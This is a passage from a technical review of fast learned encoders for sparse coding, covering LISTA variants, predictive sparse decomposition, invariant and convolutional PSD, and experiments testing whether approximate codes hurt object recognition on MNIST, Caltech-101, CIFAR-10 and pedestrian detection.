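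The two goals also lead to different filters. Analytic LISTA (ALISTA; Liu and colleagues, 2019) calculates W from the dictionary in advance to minimize the overlaps between filters and atoms, then learns only a step size and a threshold for each layer. A 16-layer network therefore has 32 learned numbers, compared with about 6 million for a LISTA with separate full matrices in each layer at the sizes Chen and colleagues used. According to *Algorithm Unrolling*, such a network can asymptotically be as efficient as a fully trained one at recovering true codes. But Ablin and colleagues show that ALISTA can't converge to exact codes, because its filters don't line up with the atoms, and it failed to do so in their experiments.

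In the three-atom example, the true code for (1, 0) would be (1, 0, 0) and the exact code is (0.9, 0, 0). A network can't converge to both, so its training target matters. *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery* (Nagahisa, Hayakawa and Iiguni, 2025) compared the two targets for an ISTA network that learns only its step sizes. Training on true codes gave more accurate estimates of those codes, but the network did not minimize the sparse coding objective. Training on the objective gave almost the same codes as ISTA in fewer steps.

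They also tested a version with a hard threshold, which sets small coefficients to zero without shrinking the others. Both targets gave similar accuracy under the training conditions, but the network trained on the objective was more robust when the test conditions differed. LISTA's original training on exact codes falls between these methods. It trains the network toward the minimum of the objective, but it penalizes distance from the exact code even where the objective hardly changes.

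### Other ways to choose the active units

Much of the difficulty is deciding which units should be active. Once these are known, finding their coefficients is close to an ordinary linear problem. In *Fast approximations to structured sparse coding and applications to object classification*, Szlam, Gregor and LeCun (2012) replaced the layers of competition with a decision tree. A series of yes-or-no tests leads each input to a leaf, which lists the few atoms that the code may use. Multiplying the input once by a matrix stored for that list then gives the coefficients.

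In one experiment, 256 atoms and 512 groups of five atoms each were learned from patches of 8 × 8 pixels. The groups could overlap, and half of the atoms belonged to six or more groups. This method avoids false activations outside the group, but it fixes in advance which atoms can appear together. With a tree in place of an exact search, a complete recognition system processed 20 images of 321 × 481 pixels per second on a laptop.

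*Semi-Unified Sparse Dictionary Learning with Learnable Top-K LISTA and FISTA Encoders* (2025) keeps the layers of LISTA but replaces the soft threshold with a rule that keeps only the K largest entries. Like LCoD's choice of a unit, this rule doesn't depend on contrast. For any multiple of (1, 0), comparing the input with the three atoms and keeping the largest match selects unit 1 alone. But if K is too large, say 2, the rule would also keep unit 2, and only the later layers could correct its coefficient. The system can also run FISTA without learned parameters on the same dictionary, so users can choose between a trained encoder and a search that is certain to converge.

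### A learned guess followed by a search

Gregor and LeCun suggested using LCoD's output as the starting point for coordinate descent when an application needs accurate codes. Since the sparse coding objective is convex in the code, the search has a guarantee that the encoder alone lacks: it converges to the exact code, provided that code is unique, and a poor starting point only makes it take longer.

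Starting ISTA from a good guess can save many steps. In the three-atom example, if an encoder outputs (0.9, 0.1, 0) for the input (1, 0), ISTA removes the false activation of unit 2 in 6 steps instead of 25. ISTA also corrects errors of contrast because it works from the actual residual.

*Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* tested this combination in a model with two layers of sparse codes, where the second describes the first. A LISTA-style encoder produced the initial codes, and a few ISTA steps on the full objective refined them. The hybrid had lower test loss and reconstruction error than the encoder alone on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing), and grey-scale versions of small photographs. Most of the improvement came from the first few refinement steps.

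The table gives some of the results for Fashion-MNIST. A learned stage is one application of the soft threshold in the encoder, so a single stage corresponds to a LISTA with no steps of competition:

| Learned stages | ISTA steps | Test loss | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.499 | 0.074 |
| 1 | 5 | 5.457 | 0.246 |
| 1 | 7 | 5.449 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 1 | 5.474 | 0.129 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.504 | 0.196 |

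The one-stage encoder alone took about 0.03 milliseconds, while a hundred steps of ISTA took several milliseconds. Adding refinement steps lowered the loss more reliably than adding learned stages, but the differences are small. Going from one ISTA step to seven lowered the loss by less than 1% and took 4.5 times as long. The loss also varied by about 0.01 between random seeds, so some settings are hard to tell apart.

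The finding that more learned stages don't reliably help doesn't necessarily contradict the 2010 results, where every additional step reduced the error, because the two experiments measured different things. Gregor and LeCun trained LISTA to match exact codes for a fixed dictionary, while the hybrid study trained the encoder on the loss itself, with a new dictionary for each setting. The hybrid study's encoder also works through the two layers from the bottom up, so the second layer's code can't influence the first, however many learned stages are added. The refinement steps use the errors of both layers.

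The hybrid model's first layer had 256 units for images of 784 or 1,024 pixels, so its dictionary was smaller than the input. The 2010 dictionary was a harder test for an encoder because it was four times overcomplete, and many atoms could explain the same patch.

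## Do approximate codes make worse features for recognition?

The New York group wanted fast codes mainly for recognizing objects in images. For this purpose, the encoder's large errors matter only if they lead a classifier to make more mistakes. In 2008, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues found no increase in mistakes, but Gregor and LeCun measured a small one in 2010.

### Digits and objects in 2008

On MNIST, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues learned codes of 256 units for whole digits and trained a linear classifier on the encoder's predictions. They used 10, 100 or 1,000 labelled examples per digit and compared PSD with PCA, an RBM and SESM. PSD had the highest reconstruction error of the four methods and the lowest classification error. Earlier results with SESM had suggested that the best reconstruction doesn't give the best classification. But this test did not include exact codes, so it can't show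 whether replacing them with predictions increases classification error.

A second test, which did include them, used Caltech-101, a set of photographs of objects in 101 categories. The recognition system converted each photograph to greyscale, shrank it to 151 pixels on the longer side, evened out the local contrast and computed a 64-unit code at each of 128 × 128 positions. It then took the absolute value of every coefficient, averaged neighbouring positions to reduce the grid to 30 × 30, and passed the result to a linear classifier. With 30 training images per category, the system reached 53% accuracy.

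The group replaced the predictions with exact codes from feature-sign search and compared accuracies at equal sparsity, measured by the average sum of absolute coefficients. They report that the predicted codes gave higher accuracy. However, they show the accuracies only as curves and consider differences within 1% statistically insignificant, so a cautious reading is that the predicted codes were no worse.

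Codes with equal sums can also have different numbers of active units. A sum of 5 can come from five coefficients of 1 or fifty of 0.1, and a tanh encoder produces many small coefficients where an exact search would produce zeros. If these weak responses help the classifier, the encoder had an advantage unrelated to how well it predicts exact codes.

The difference in speed was much clearer. The encoder was more than 100 times as fast as feature-sign search, and more than 800 times as fast at the sparsity that gave the highest accuracy. The encoder takes the same time for every input, while feature-sign search takes longer when more units are active because it has to solve larger systems of equations. The larger speedup at the most accurate setting therefore suggests that the best accuracy came from relatively dense codes.

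### Exact codes on MNIST

Gregor and LeCun tested directly whether a smaller prediction error leads to better recognition. They trained a linear classifier on exact codes, on codes from learned coordinate descent, and on codes from ordinary coordinate descent stopped early. In one version of the test, a single code of 784 units described the whole digit. In the other, 25 overlapping patches of 16 × 16 pixels had codes of 256 units each, for a total of 6,400 features. The prediction error in the table is the squared distance from the exact code:

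| Source of the code | Prediction error, whole image | Classification error, whole image | Prediction error, patches | Classification error, patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 0 | 2.15% | 0 | 1.33% |
| Learned coordinate descent, 10 steps | 0.66 | 2.32% | 0.22 | 1.42% |
| One-layer encoder | 1.07 | 2.65% | 0.70 | 1.66% |
| Ordinary coordinate descent, 10 steps | 12.0 | 5.24% | 2.75 | 1.58% |

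Exact codes did best in both versions. On the 10,000 test images, the one-layer encoder's codes led to 50 more mistakes than exact codes with whole images and 33 more with patches, about a quarter more in each case. Gregor and LeCun consider differences of less than 0.1 percentage points insignificant on MNIST, and both of these differences are well above that.

Ten learned steps removed 33 of the 50 extra mistakes with whole images and 24 of the 33 with patches. The remaining difference is 0.17 points for whole images, outside the margin, and 0.09 points for patches, just inside it. The steps added only 10% to the one-layer encoder's running time with whole images. With patches they roughly doubled it, but exact search took about 37 times as long.

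Among the learned encoders, those that predicted the exact code more closely generally gave better recognition. With patches, the classification error fell from 1.66% with no steps to 1.39% with 50. But distance from the exact code doesn't reliably predict recognition accuracy when the codes come from different methods. On patches, ordinary coordinate descent stopped after ten steps had four times the prediction error of the one-layer encoder, yet classified better by an insignificant 0.08 points. With no steps, its prediction error was 273, or 390 times that of the one-layer encoder, but its classification error was only 2.24%.

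Gregor and LeCun also tried learning the dictionary with the same truncated search that later encoded the digits, so that the atoms could adapt to inexact codes. This did not reliably make up for the poor search. At ten steps, it lowered the classification error from 5.24% to 4.82% with whole images but raised it from 1.58% to 1.99% with patches.

The 2008 and 2010 results are less contradictory than they look. The one-layer encoder of 2010 used a soft threshold instead of PSD's tanh, and its dictionary came from ordinary sparse coding, which does nothing to make codes predictable. The Caltech-101 test was also too imprecise to detect a loss of half a percentage point, the largest difference between exact codes and the one-layer encoder on MNIST. But it would have detected a quarter more mistakes, which would have lowered the accuracy from 53% to about 41%, so the relative increase in mistakes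 on MNIST clearly did not carry over to photographs.

### Learned, random and supervised filters

If PSD's codes were good enough for recognition, it still isn't clear how much of the credit belongs to the codes. Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009), in *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?*, compared them with simpler alternatives. Their main system had two stages of feature extraction followed by a classifier. Each stage applied a bank of filters with the same tanh and gains as PSD's encoder. Up to three further operations followed:

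1. Rectification takes the absolute value of each response.
2. Local contrast normalization subtracts a weighted average of the neighbouring responses and divides the result by their standard deviation.
3. Average pooling replaces neighbouring responses with their mean, on a coarser grid.

The filters came from PSD, from supervised training or from a random number generator. In some runs, PSD provided the starting values and supervised training then adjusted the whole system. These were some of the accuracies on Caltech-101:

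| Filters | Operations after the filters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PSD, then supervised training | Normalization, pooling | 31.0% |
| PSD, then supervised training | Rectification, pooling | 60.0% |
| PSD, then supervised training | Rectification, normalization, pooling | 65.5% |
| Random, never trained | Rectification, normalization, pooling | 62.9% |

Adding rectification to the system with normalization more than doubled its accuracy. Using random filters instead of filters trained with both PSD and supervision lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points. Rectification matters so much because responses to an edge are positive or negative depending on which side is brighter, and without rectification, responses of opposite sign cancel out when averaged.

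To find out why random filters work, Jarrett and colleagues searched for the input patterns that produce the strongest response after pooling. The patterns were striped gratings at particular orientations, fainter and noisier than those for trained filters but otherwise similar. A random filter is slightly asymmetric, and the operations after it turn this asymmetry into a stronger response to one orientation. In the two-stage system, hand-designed filters did considerably worse than random ones. The hand-designed filters were Gabor functions in the first stage and templates taken from the first stage's outputs in the second.

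These results weaken the case that recognition depends on accurate codes. A random filter bank doesn't approximate the exact code for any learned dictionary, yet it came within 2.6 points of the best system in the table. The difference between predicted and exact codes is therefore very unlikely to have been the main limit on accuracy on this benchmark.

However, Caltech-101 has few labelled images. Jarrett and colleagues also used NORB, which shows objects from five categories in many poses and lighting conditions, with up to 4,860 training images per category. With few training images, random filters did about as well as supervised ones, but the random filters' error remained high as the number of images grew. On the full training set, supervised filters had an error of 5.6% with rectification and normalization, and 6.9% without either. The group did not test PSD filters on NORB, so these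 results only show the value of learning filters from labels.

A follow-up written in 2011, *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?*, added CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories with 5,000 training images each. Two-stage systems with tanh encoders had these accuracies after supervised training:

| Preparation for supervised training | Caltech-101 | CIFAR-10 |
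|---|---|---|
| Random starting filters | 65.4% | 70.0% |
| Random starting filters, with a sparsity penalty during training | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Filters learned first by PSD-style training | 66.2% | 74.7% |

On Caltech-101, learning filters from sparse codes gave a gain of only 0.8 points, while results varied by about 1 point across random splits of the data. Penalizing active units during supervised training worked better and required no search for codes. On CIFAR-10, PSD-style training gave a gain of 4.7 points and did slightly better than this penalty. Unsupervised features can therefore still help when labels are plentiful.

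The same study compared the tanh encoder with a more accurate one that used a smooth soft threshold and one step of competition between units, much like a one-step LISTA. After supervised training, the more accurate encoder reached 67.8% on Caltech-101, compared with 66.2% for the tanh encoder. On CIFAR-10 the difference was 0.1 points. This is a weak test of whether more accurate codes make better features, because supervised training changes both encoders and no longer requires them to predict sparse codes.

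Changing the objective used to find the codes helped more. When the codes also had to separate the categories, recognition accuracy with the more accurate encoder rose from 67.8% to 70.6% on Caltech-101 and from 74.8% to 77.6% on CIFAR-10. These codes are worse by design on the original sparse coding objective, since they give up some reconstruction or sparsity to make classification easier.

### Features that don't imitate the exact code

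Other groups used simple filter responses as features instead of predicting exact codes. Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, combined different dictionaries with different encoders. With a dictionary of 1,600 atoms learned by sparse coding, sparse codes found by search reached 78.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a soft threshold applied to the match between the input and each atom reached 78.9%. On a harder version of NORB, search did slightly better, at 94.1% versus 93.5%.

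This encoder performs the same calculation as coordinate descent with no steps, except that its threshold is chosen separately. On MNIST patches, coordinate descent with no steps did clearly worse than exact codes (2.24% versus 1.33% error). A simple filter response can therefore replace the search on some images but not on others.

In *Are Sparse Representations Really Relevant for Image Classification?* (2011), Rigamonti, Brown and Lepetit removed even the threshold. They learned filters by sparse coding, then compared the filters' plain responses with codes found by search. The plain responses classified at least as well on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-101, and accuracy fell as the searched codes became sparser. On CIFAR-10 images with a little added noise, plain responses reached 69.4% accuracy. Searched codes reached 68.7% when 83% of their coefficients were non-zero, but 54.4% when 11% were.

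With much more random noise in the pixels, however, searched codes did better than plain responses (63.5% versus 60.3%). A few atoms can rebuild an edge but not random noise, so the search leaves most of the noise in the reconstruction error. When Rigamonti and colleagues instead drew random lines over the images, searched codes again did worse than plain responses. Lines are easy to rebuild from edge-like atoms, so the search concentrated on the lines at the expense of the object.

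They still found sparsity useful for learning the filters, since filters learned with a sparsity penalty gave better accuracy than random ones, even when the system used their plain responses. They also found that the features were dense after pooling, whichever method produced the codes. The classifier in such a system never receives a sparse code, so it can't benefit from the zeros directly.

*Dictionary learning for fast classification based on soft-thresholding* (2014) turned this approach into a training method. It learns a dictionary for soft-threshold features, requiring only that the features classify the training examples well, not that they be close to sparse codes.

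### Stability

The simplest explanation for why predicted codes perform well is that they are more stable than exact ones, as they were in the video test. If a small shift of an object changes its code completely, a classifier has to learn from examples that both codes belong to the same category.

Luther and Seung (2022), in *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*, measured this effect in exact codes of 784 units for MNIST digits. They compared how far the code moved, relative to the size of the change in the pixels, for three tiny changes to the image: random noise, a slight warping of the digit, and a step towards another digit. The codes were most sensitive to warping, although a slightly warped digit is still the same digit. The hidden layer of a network trained to classify digits was less sensitive to warping than to a step towards another digit.

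The cause is the overlap between atoms. Suppose two atoms d₁ and d₂ of length one are both active, and the input changes slightly in the direction d₁ − d₂. The exact code then changes by

‖Δz‖ / ‖Δx‖ = 1 / √(1 − d₁ᵀd₂)

For an overlap of 0.5, the code moves 1.4 times as far as the input. For the two similar atoms in the section on PSD, which have an overlap of 0.98, it moves 7.1 times as far, matching the factor in that example. In the MNIST dictionary, the difference between two strongly overlapping atoms often looked like a small shift of a stroke, so slightly shifting a stroke is the kind of change that moves an exact code furthest.

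Luther and Seung then trained classifiers on these codes. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns each image the label of the most similar training example, did worse with exact codes than with the original pixels. A linear classifier trained with few labels also did worse. With many labels, it did better with exact codes than with pixels, but no better than with features from a random feedforward network.

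Instability can't always be decisive, since Gregor and LeCun got their lowest whole-image error on MNIST with exact codes of 784 units. It more plausibly explains the results on Caltech-101, where the classifier had only 30 examples per category to learn which codes belong together. But Kavukcuoglu and colleagues measured stability on video and accuracy on photographs in separate experiments, and did not test whether one caused the other.

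### What a linear classifier can correct

A linear classifier also doesn't need exact coefficients. It scores each category by multiplying each coefficient by a learned weight and adding up the results. If an encoder activates the right units but makes every coefficient too small by the same factor, larger weights give the same scores. A classifier for ten digits computes only ten weighted sums, so many errors in a code of 784 units don't change the result.

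The classifier can undo some false activations. In the three-atom example from the previous section, the atoms are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and the simplest one-layer encoder applies a soft threshold of 0.1 to the matches. Its codes for the three atoms are (0.9, 0.7, 0), (0.7, 0.9, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.9), while each exact code has a single coefficient of 0.9. To detect the second atom from the exact codes, the classifier can use the weights (0, 1, 0), which give scores of 0, 0.9 and 0. With the encoder's codes, the weights (−9.0, 11.6, −6.4) give the same scores, apart from rounding.

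In this example, the predicted codes contain all the information the classifier needs, but extracting it means subtracting large numbers from each other. That requires large weights, which amplify noise and which regularization penalizes to avoid overfitting. This may be why the encoder whose weights were copied from the dictionary did so badly on whole MNIST digits, misclassifying 6.74% of them. Learned filters prevent most false activations, so the classifier has much less to correct.

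Overlapping atoms thus cause difficulties for both kinds of code. An exact search always separates the contributions of similar atoms, which makes its output sensitive to small shifts. A one-layer encoder leaves those contributions mixed, so the classifier has to separate them when the categories depend on the difference. This could explain why the better choice depends on the data. Recognizing what is in a photograph may not require knowing which of two nearly identical edges is present, so separating them would add instability with little benefit. But a slight difference in a pen stroke can distinguish a 4 from a 9. None of the experiments tested this explanation directly.

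These results come from experiments with small images, one or two layers of features and mostly linear classifiers. According to Luther and Seung, researchers have since largely abandoned this approach to recognition in favour of networks trained directly on labels. More recently, networks trained to give the same output for distorted copies of an image have also made progress. The accuracies are therefore useful for comparing codes within one experiment, but they provide little evidence about which features are best for recognition today.

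Classification accuracy also doesn't test whether individual units are right. Suppose one unit of an exact code responds to a vertical edge with coefficient z₁ and another responds to a horizontal edge with coefficient z₂. If an encoder outputs z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ instead, a linear classifier can still compute the same scores, because half the sum of the outputs is z₁ and half their difference is z₂. But either edge alone activates both of the encoder's units, so neither unit identifies which edge is present.

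## How were the codes made tolerant of small shifts and efficient over whole images?

Some weaknesses of PSD's features come from sparse coding itself and from learning atoms on small patches, and have little to do with how accurately the encoder predicts exact codes.

Exact codes are sensitive to small shifts, even when the atoms don't overlap. Suppose each atom is a single bright pixel, and the input is a patch with one bright pixel of value 1. With λ = 0.1 in the original sparse coding objective, the exact code has a coefficient of 0.9 for the matching atom and zeros elsewhere. If the pixel moves one place to the side, the 0.9 moves to a different unit, and the two codes are as far apart as the codes for bright pixels in opposite corners. Edge-like atoms are wider, so the change is less abrupt.

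The other weakness is redundancy. A patch dictionary has to reconstruct an edge wherever it falls within the patch, so it learns copies of the same edge at several positions. A recognition system then applies every filter at every position in the image, so one filter can detect the edge everywhere and the shifted copies add little. Kavukcuoglu observed many such copies among the filters in the 2008 experiments on Caltech-101, and suggests they might explain why accuracy levelled off as the group added filters.

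### Separating a feature from its position

Boureau, Ranzato and colleagues (2007), in *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Feature Hierarchies with Applications to Object Recognition*, dealt with position before PSD existed. Their encoder slides each filter across the patch and keeps only its strongest response as the code for that filter (max pooling). It passes the position of that response to the decoder separately.

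The decoder needs the position of a filter's strongest response to rebuild the patch. Suppose a filter detects bright pixels and the input is the row (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The strongest response is 1, at position 3. If the bright pixel moves to position 4, the code is still 1 and only the recorded position changes. The decoder places a copy of the filter's atom at the recorded position and multiplies it by the code. Without the position, the decoder would receive the same code for both rows and could at best blur the pixel over both places.

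Training follows the 2006 model, except that the positions stay fixed while the search improves the code. For recognition, the system discards the positions and gives the classifier only the pooled responses. Boureau and colleagues trained a second layer in the same way on the outputs of the first. A supervised classifier using the features had 0.64% error on MNIST and 54% accuracy on Caltech-101 with 30 training images per category. In a companion paper from the same year, Ranzato and LeCun applied shift-invariant features to images of documents.

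Learned filters seem to matter more with max pooling than they did in the best systems of Jarrett and colleagues, where random filters worked almost as well. In Kavukcuoglu's thesis, two-stage systems that normalize contrast and then apply max pooling reached 56.0% on Caltech-101 with PSD filters and 37.6% with random ones, without supervised training of the filters.

Max pooling in the 2007 design keeps one response per filter, so if the same edge appears twice in a pooling window, the code can represent only one of them. The design also builds in tolerance of shifts by hand and has no similar tolerance of rotations or other distortions.

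### Groups of similar units

Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and colleagues (2009), in *Learning Invariant Features through Topographic Filter Maps*, wanted features that tolerate other small changes too. Their method, invariant PSD, arranges the code units on a two-dimensional grid and covers the grid with overlapping square groups. The activity of group i is

vᵢ = √(Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ²)

where the sum runs over the units in the group and the fixed weights wⱼ are largest at its centre. The objective for one input is

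‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ vᵢ + α‖z − f(x)‖²

This is PSD's objective with the sum of group activities in place of the sum of absolute values. If every group contained a single unit, the two objectives would be the same.

If we ignore the weights and overlaps, the group penalty for two units of size 1 is √(1² + 1²) = √2, or about 1.41, when they are in the same group, and 1 + 1 = 2 when they are in separate groups. The ordinary penalty is 2 in both cases. The group penalty therefore favours codes whose active units belong to a few groups.

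Within a group, the same penalty spreads activity across units. Suppose one unit has a coefficient of 1 and a second unit's coefficient rises from 0 to 0.1. The penalty rises by 0.1 if the second unit is in a group with no other active units, but by only 0.005 if it shares the first unit's group. Once a neighbour in its group is active, a unit whose atom matches even a little of the remaining error can therefore become active with almost no increase in the penalty.

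Kavukcuoglu and colleagues fixed the groups before training and let the atoms adapt to them. Units in the same group tend to be active on the same patches, so their atoms come to resemble each other. In one run, they learned 400 atoms of 12 × 12 pixels, arranged on a 20-by-20 grid whose opposite sides join up. The groups measured 6 × 6 units and overlapped their neighbours by four rows or columns, so each unit belonged to nine groups. Because of these overlaps, the learned edges changed gradually in orientation, position and scale across the grid, forming a topographic map.

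The exact group size, overlap and sparsity weight λ had little effect on the kind of atoms that training produced, unless λ was extreme. With a very high λ, the atoms looked like K-means prototypes because each patch had to be rebuilt from very few of them. With a very low λ, they looked like random patterns, since almost any overcomplete dictionary can rebuild a patch if many units are active.

After training, the group activities serve as the features. If a small shift of an edge changes the coefficients of two units in a group from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), the codes are 0.89 apart, but the group activity is 1 in both cases. The features also take less space, since the recognition system had 512 code units but only 128 groups.

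The encoder has the same form as PSD's. It predicts the individual coefficients, and the formula above converts them to group activities. Grouping ought to make some of the encoder's errors harmless. In earlier sections, a one-layer encoder often divided activity wrongly between similar atoms. If the exact code for two such atoms in a group is (1, 0) and the encoder predicts (0.7, 0.7), the prediction is 0.76 away from the exact code, but the group activity is 0.99 instead of 1. The experiments didn't test this directly, because they measured the finished features and not the prediction error.

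### Tests of invariant PSD

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues compared the features with SIFT, a widely used hand-designed descriptor that summarizes the edge directions in a patch as 128 numbers. They shifted 16 × 16 pixel patches horizontally by up to 16 pixels and measured how far each method's features moved from their original values, averaged over 100 patches. They then scaled the methods' curves to have the same value at 16 pixels, where the shifted patch has almost nothing in common with the original.

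For very small shifts, SIFT features changed less than those of invariant PSD. But SIFT divides a patch into fixed sub-windows, and its features changed sharply once the pattern crossed from one to another. Over the full range of shifts, invariant PSD features generally changed least. The order was similar when the patch was also rotated by 25 degrees. A version with one unit per group, which is equivalent to PSD, was considerably less stable than the version with larger groups. On video, PSD's smooth encoder had produced codes that varied much less between frames than exact codes did, but this test shows that a smooth encoder alone does not give much tolerance of shifts.

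The recognition results were mixed. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly, with SIFT in its version without rotation invariance for the linear classifiers:

| Task | Invariant PSD | SIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101, linear classifier | 50.9% | 51.2% |
| Caltech-101, pyramid classifier, 34 × 34 positions | 59.6% | 65% |
| Five kinds of animal in 32 × 32 pixel images | 54% | 53% |
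| MNIST, 25 positions per digit | 99.0% | 98.5% |

The pyramid classifier assigns the features to clusters and counts the features from each cluster in regions of several sizes. With this classifier and the same grid of positions, SIFT did clearly better than invariant PSD on photographs. Invariant PSD reached 65.5% accuracy only with features computed at 120 × 120 positions. According to Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, computing the features for one patch took about 4 milliseconds, so computing them separately at all 14,400 positions would take almost a minute per image.

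The animal test had only 200 test images, so a difference of one percentage point is two images. The MNIST result is stronger because it comes from 10,000 test images, on which invariant PSD made about 100 errors and SIFT about 150. It supports the group's case for learning features from data, since SIFT was designed for photographs, not pen strokes.

More invariance does not always help recognition. Rotation-invariant SIFT reached 45.2% on Caltech-101 with the linear classifier, six points below ordinary SIFT, presumably because the orientation of an edge helps to identify an object. These tests also do not show that learned groups give better recognition than simple averaging over neighbouring positions. In Kavukcuoglu's thesis, ordinary PSD features with rectification, contrast normalization and such averaging reached 64.0% with a pyramid classifier, close to the best figure for invariant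 PSD, although the two systems differed in other ways.

### Coding a whole image at once

Invariant PSD made features more stable but still learned from separate patches. Kavukcuoglu, Sermanet and colleagues (2010), in *Learning Convolutional Feature Hierarchies for Visual Recognition*, addressed the redundancy with a convolutional version of PSD, which finds one code for a whole image. Kavukcuoglu's thesis gives the objective as

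½‖x − Σᵢ Dᵢ ∗ zᵢ‖² + λ‖z‖₁ + α Σᵢ‖zᵢ − fᵢ(x)‖²

Here x is the whole image and Dᵢ is a small atom, such as a pattern of 9 × 9 pixels. The code zᵢ for this atom is a map with one coefficient for each position. The convolution Dᵢ ∗ zᵢ places a copy of the atom at every position, multiplies each copy by the coefficient there and adds up the scaled copies.

Suppose an image is a long row of dark pixels with one bright pixel, and the patches are three pixels wide. Three overlapping patches contain the bright pixel, on the right, in the middle and on the left. A patch dictionary needs three atoms to rebuild them, (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), and the separate codes have three active units in total. The convolutional model needs only one atom and one active coefficient because it codes the whole image together, so explaining away works between positions as well as between atoms.

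This makes the search larger, because with 64 atoms the code has about 64 times as many coefficients as the image has pixels. The group adapted coordinate descent, which uses the overlaps between atoms. Copies of two atoms can overlap at many different offsets, so the algorithm needs a value for each offset instead of one per pair. For atoms of 9 × 9 pixels, each pair has 17 × 17, or 289, overlaps. These do not depend on the position in the image, so the algorithm can compute them once for a given dictionary and use them everywhere.

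In the middle of an image, 81 positions of a 9 × 9 atom cover each pixel, but only one position covers a corner pixel. Few coefficients are therefore available to reconstruct the pixels near the border, and these coefficients can grow much larger than the rest. A mask that removes or gradually scales down the border's contribution reduced this effect.

Kavukcuoglu compared 128 atoms learned convolutionally with 128 learned from patches. The patch dictionary contained many similar edges at different positions. The convolutional atoms covered the range of orientations more evenly and included patterns that the patch dictionary largely lacked, such as corners at various angles and bright spots with dark surroundings. Because each convolutional atom was applied at every position, training could use the other atoms for different patterns.

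### A smoother threshold for the encoder

The group tested two convolutional encoders. One kept PSD's tanh and gains, whose failure to produce zeros becomes more of a problem when a code has so many coefficients. The other used a smooth version of the soft threshold:

sh(s) = sign(s) · [(1/β) log(exp(βb) + exp(β|s|) − 1) − b]

Here s is a filter's response, b sets the size of the threshold, and β sets how sharply the curve bends. Training adjusts b and β separately for each filter. With b = 1 and β = 10, responses of 0.5 and 2 give outputs of 0.0007 and 1.0, very close to the 0 and 1 that an ordinary soft threshold of 1 would give. With β = 1, the same responses give 0.21 and 1.21.

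The ordinary soft threshold is flat for weak responses, but the smooth version has a slope of exp(−βb) at zero. With b = 1, this slope is 0.37 when β = 1, which is large enough for easy training, but only 0.00005 when β = 10. Raising β therefore pushes weak outputs closer to zero but makes training harder. Learning β lets each filter start with a gentle curve and sharpen it later.

Kavukcuoglu writes that the new function, a smooth threshold, approximates sparse codes more closely than tanh, but recognition accuracy hardly changed. With one stage of 64 filters and no supervised training of the filters, accuracy on Caltech-101 was 57.3% with the smooth threshold and 57.1% with tanh. After supervised training, it was 56.4% with the smooth threshold and 57.6% with tanh. The group used coordinate descent with the smooth threshold and slower gradient descent with tanh, so the comparison was not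 of the functions alone. The new system's clear advantage was a much shorter training time, which came from the faster search.

### Recognition and pedestrian detection

Convolutional training itself made a larger difference. These are the accuracies on Caltech-101 for tanh encoders with a linear classifier:

| System | Trained on patches | Trained convolutionally |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, unsupervised filters | 52.2% | 57.1% |
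| One stage, then supervised training | 54.2% | 57.6% |
| Two stages, unsupervised filters | 63.7% | 65.3% |
| Two stages, then supervised training | 65.5% | 66.3% |

The gain was almost 5 points for a single stage without supervised training, but less than 1 point for two stages with it. The two-stage figure has an uncertainty of 1.5 points, so that gain may be noise. Kavukcuoglu suggests that the gains are smaller after supervised training because that training also applies the filters across whole images, so it can remove some of the redundancy that patch training leaves.

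Two-stage systems with random starting filters reached 64.7% after supervised training, only 1.6 points below the best convolutional system.

Pedestrian detection gave stronger evidence for learning filters first. The group used the INRIA collection, which has 2,416 examples of pedestrians, counting mirror images, and 1,218 photographs without pedestrians. Adding copies with small shifts and changes of scale brought the number of training examples to 11,370. The detector had 32 filters in its first stage and 64 in its second, each 7 × 7 pixels, and examined windows of 78 × 38 pixels. After each round of training, the group added the detector's worst false alarms to the training set and trained it again. Four such rounds reduced the share of pedestrians it missed from 23.6% to 11.5%, at an average of one false alarm per image.

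The same detector with random starting filters missed 14.8%. This 3.3-point difference is larger than the variation between later rounds of training, which gave miss rates from 11.5% to 12.4%. Kavukcuoglu attributes the benefit to the small number of labelled pedestrians. However, the benefit was smaller on Caltech-101, which had far fewer labelled images per category, so scarce labels can't be the whole explanation. The pedestrian experiment also didn't test patch-trained filters, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from convolutional training.

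Four other detectors did better, and the best of them missed 8.7%. Kavukcuoglu points out that the top systems used colour, higher resolution or several image scales, while his system worked on small greyscale windows at a nearly fixed scale.

### Learning which units belong together from short films

In invariant PSD, the designer decides which units form a group, and the atoms adapt. In *Efficient Learning of Sparse Invariant Representations* (completed in June 2010), Gregor and LeCun (2011) instead let the atoms form freely and then learned which ones to group. They reasoned that successive frames of a film usually have the same cause, so units active in the same short film probably represent versions of one feature.

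The model finds an ordinary exact code for each frame and adds up the absolute values over the frames, which gives a total sᵢ for each unit. A second code u then minimizes

λ Σᵢ sᵢ exp(−(Au)ᵢ) + β Σⱼ|uⱼ|

The matrix A connects the units of the second code, called invariant units, to those of the first. Turning on an invariant unit lowers the penalty on all the first-layer units connected to it, but adds a penalty of its own. For example, suppose an invariant unit has connections of 0.71 to two first-layer units, and λ and β are both 0.5. If only one of the two has been active, with a total of 1, each unit of the invariant unit's activity lowers the first-layer penalty by at most 0.35 and adds 0.5, so the invariant unit stays off. If both have totals of 1, the initial reduction is 0.71, so it turns on. Training strengthens connections to units that are often active together.

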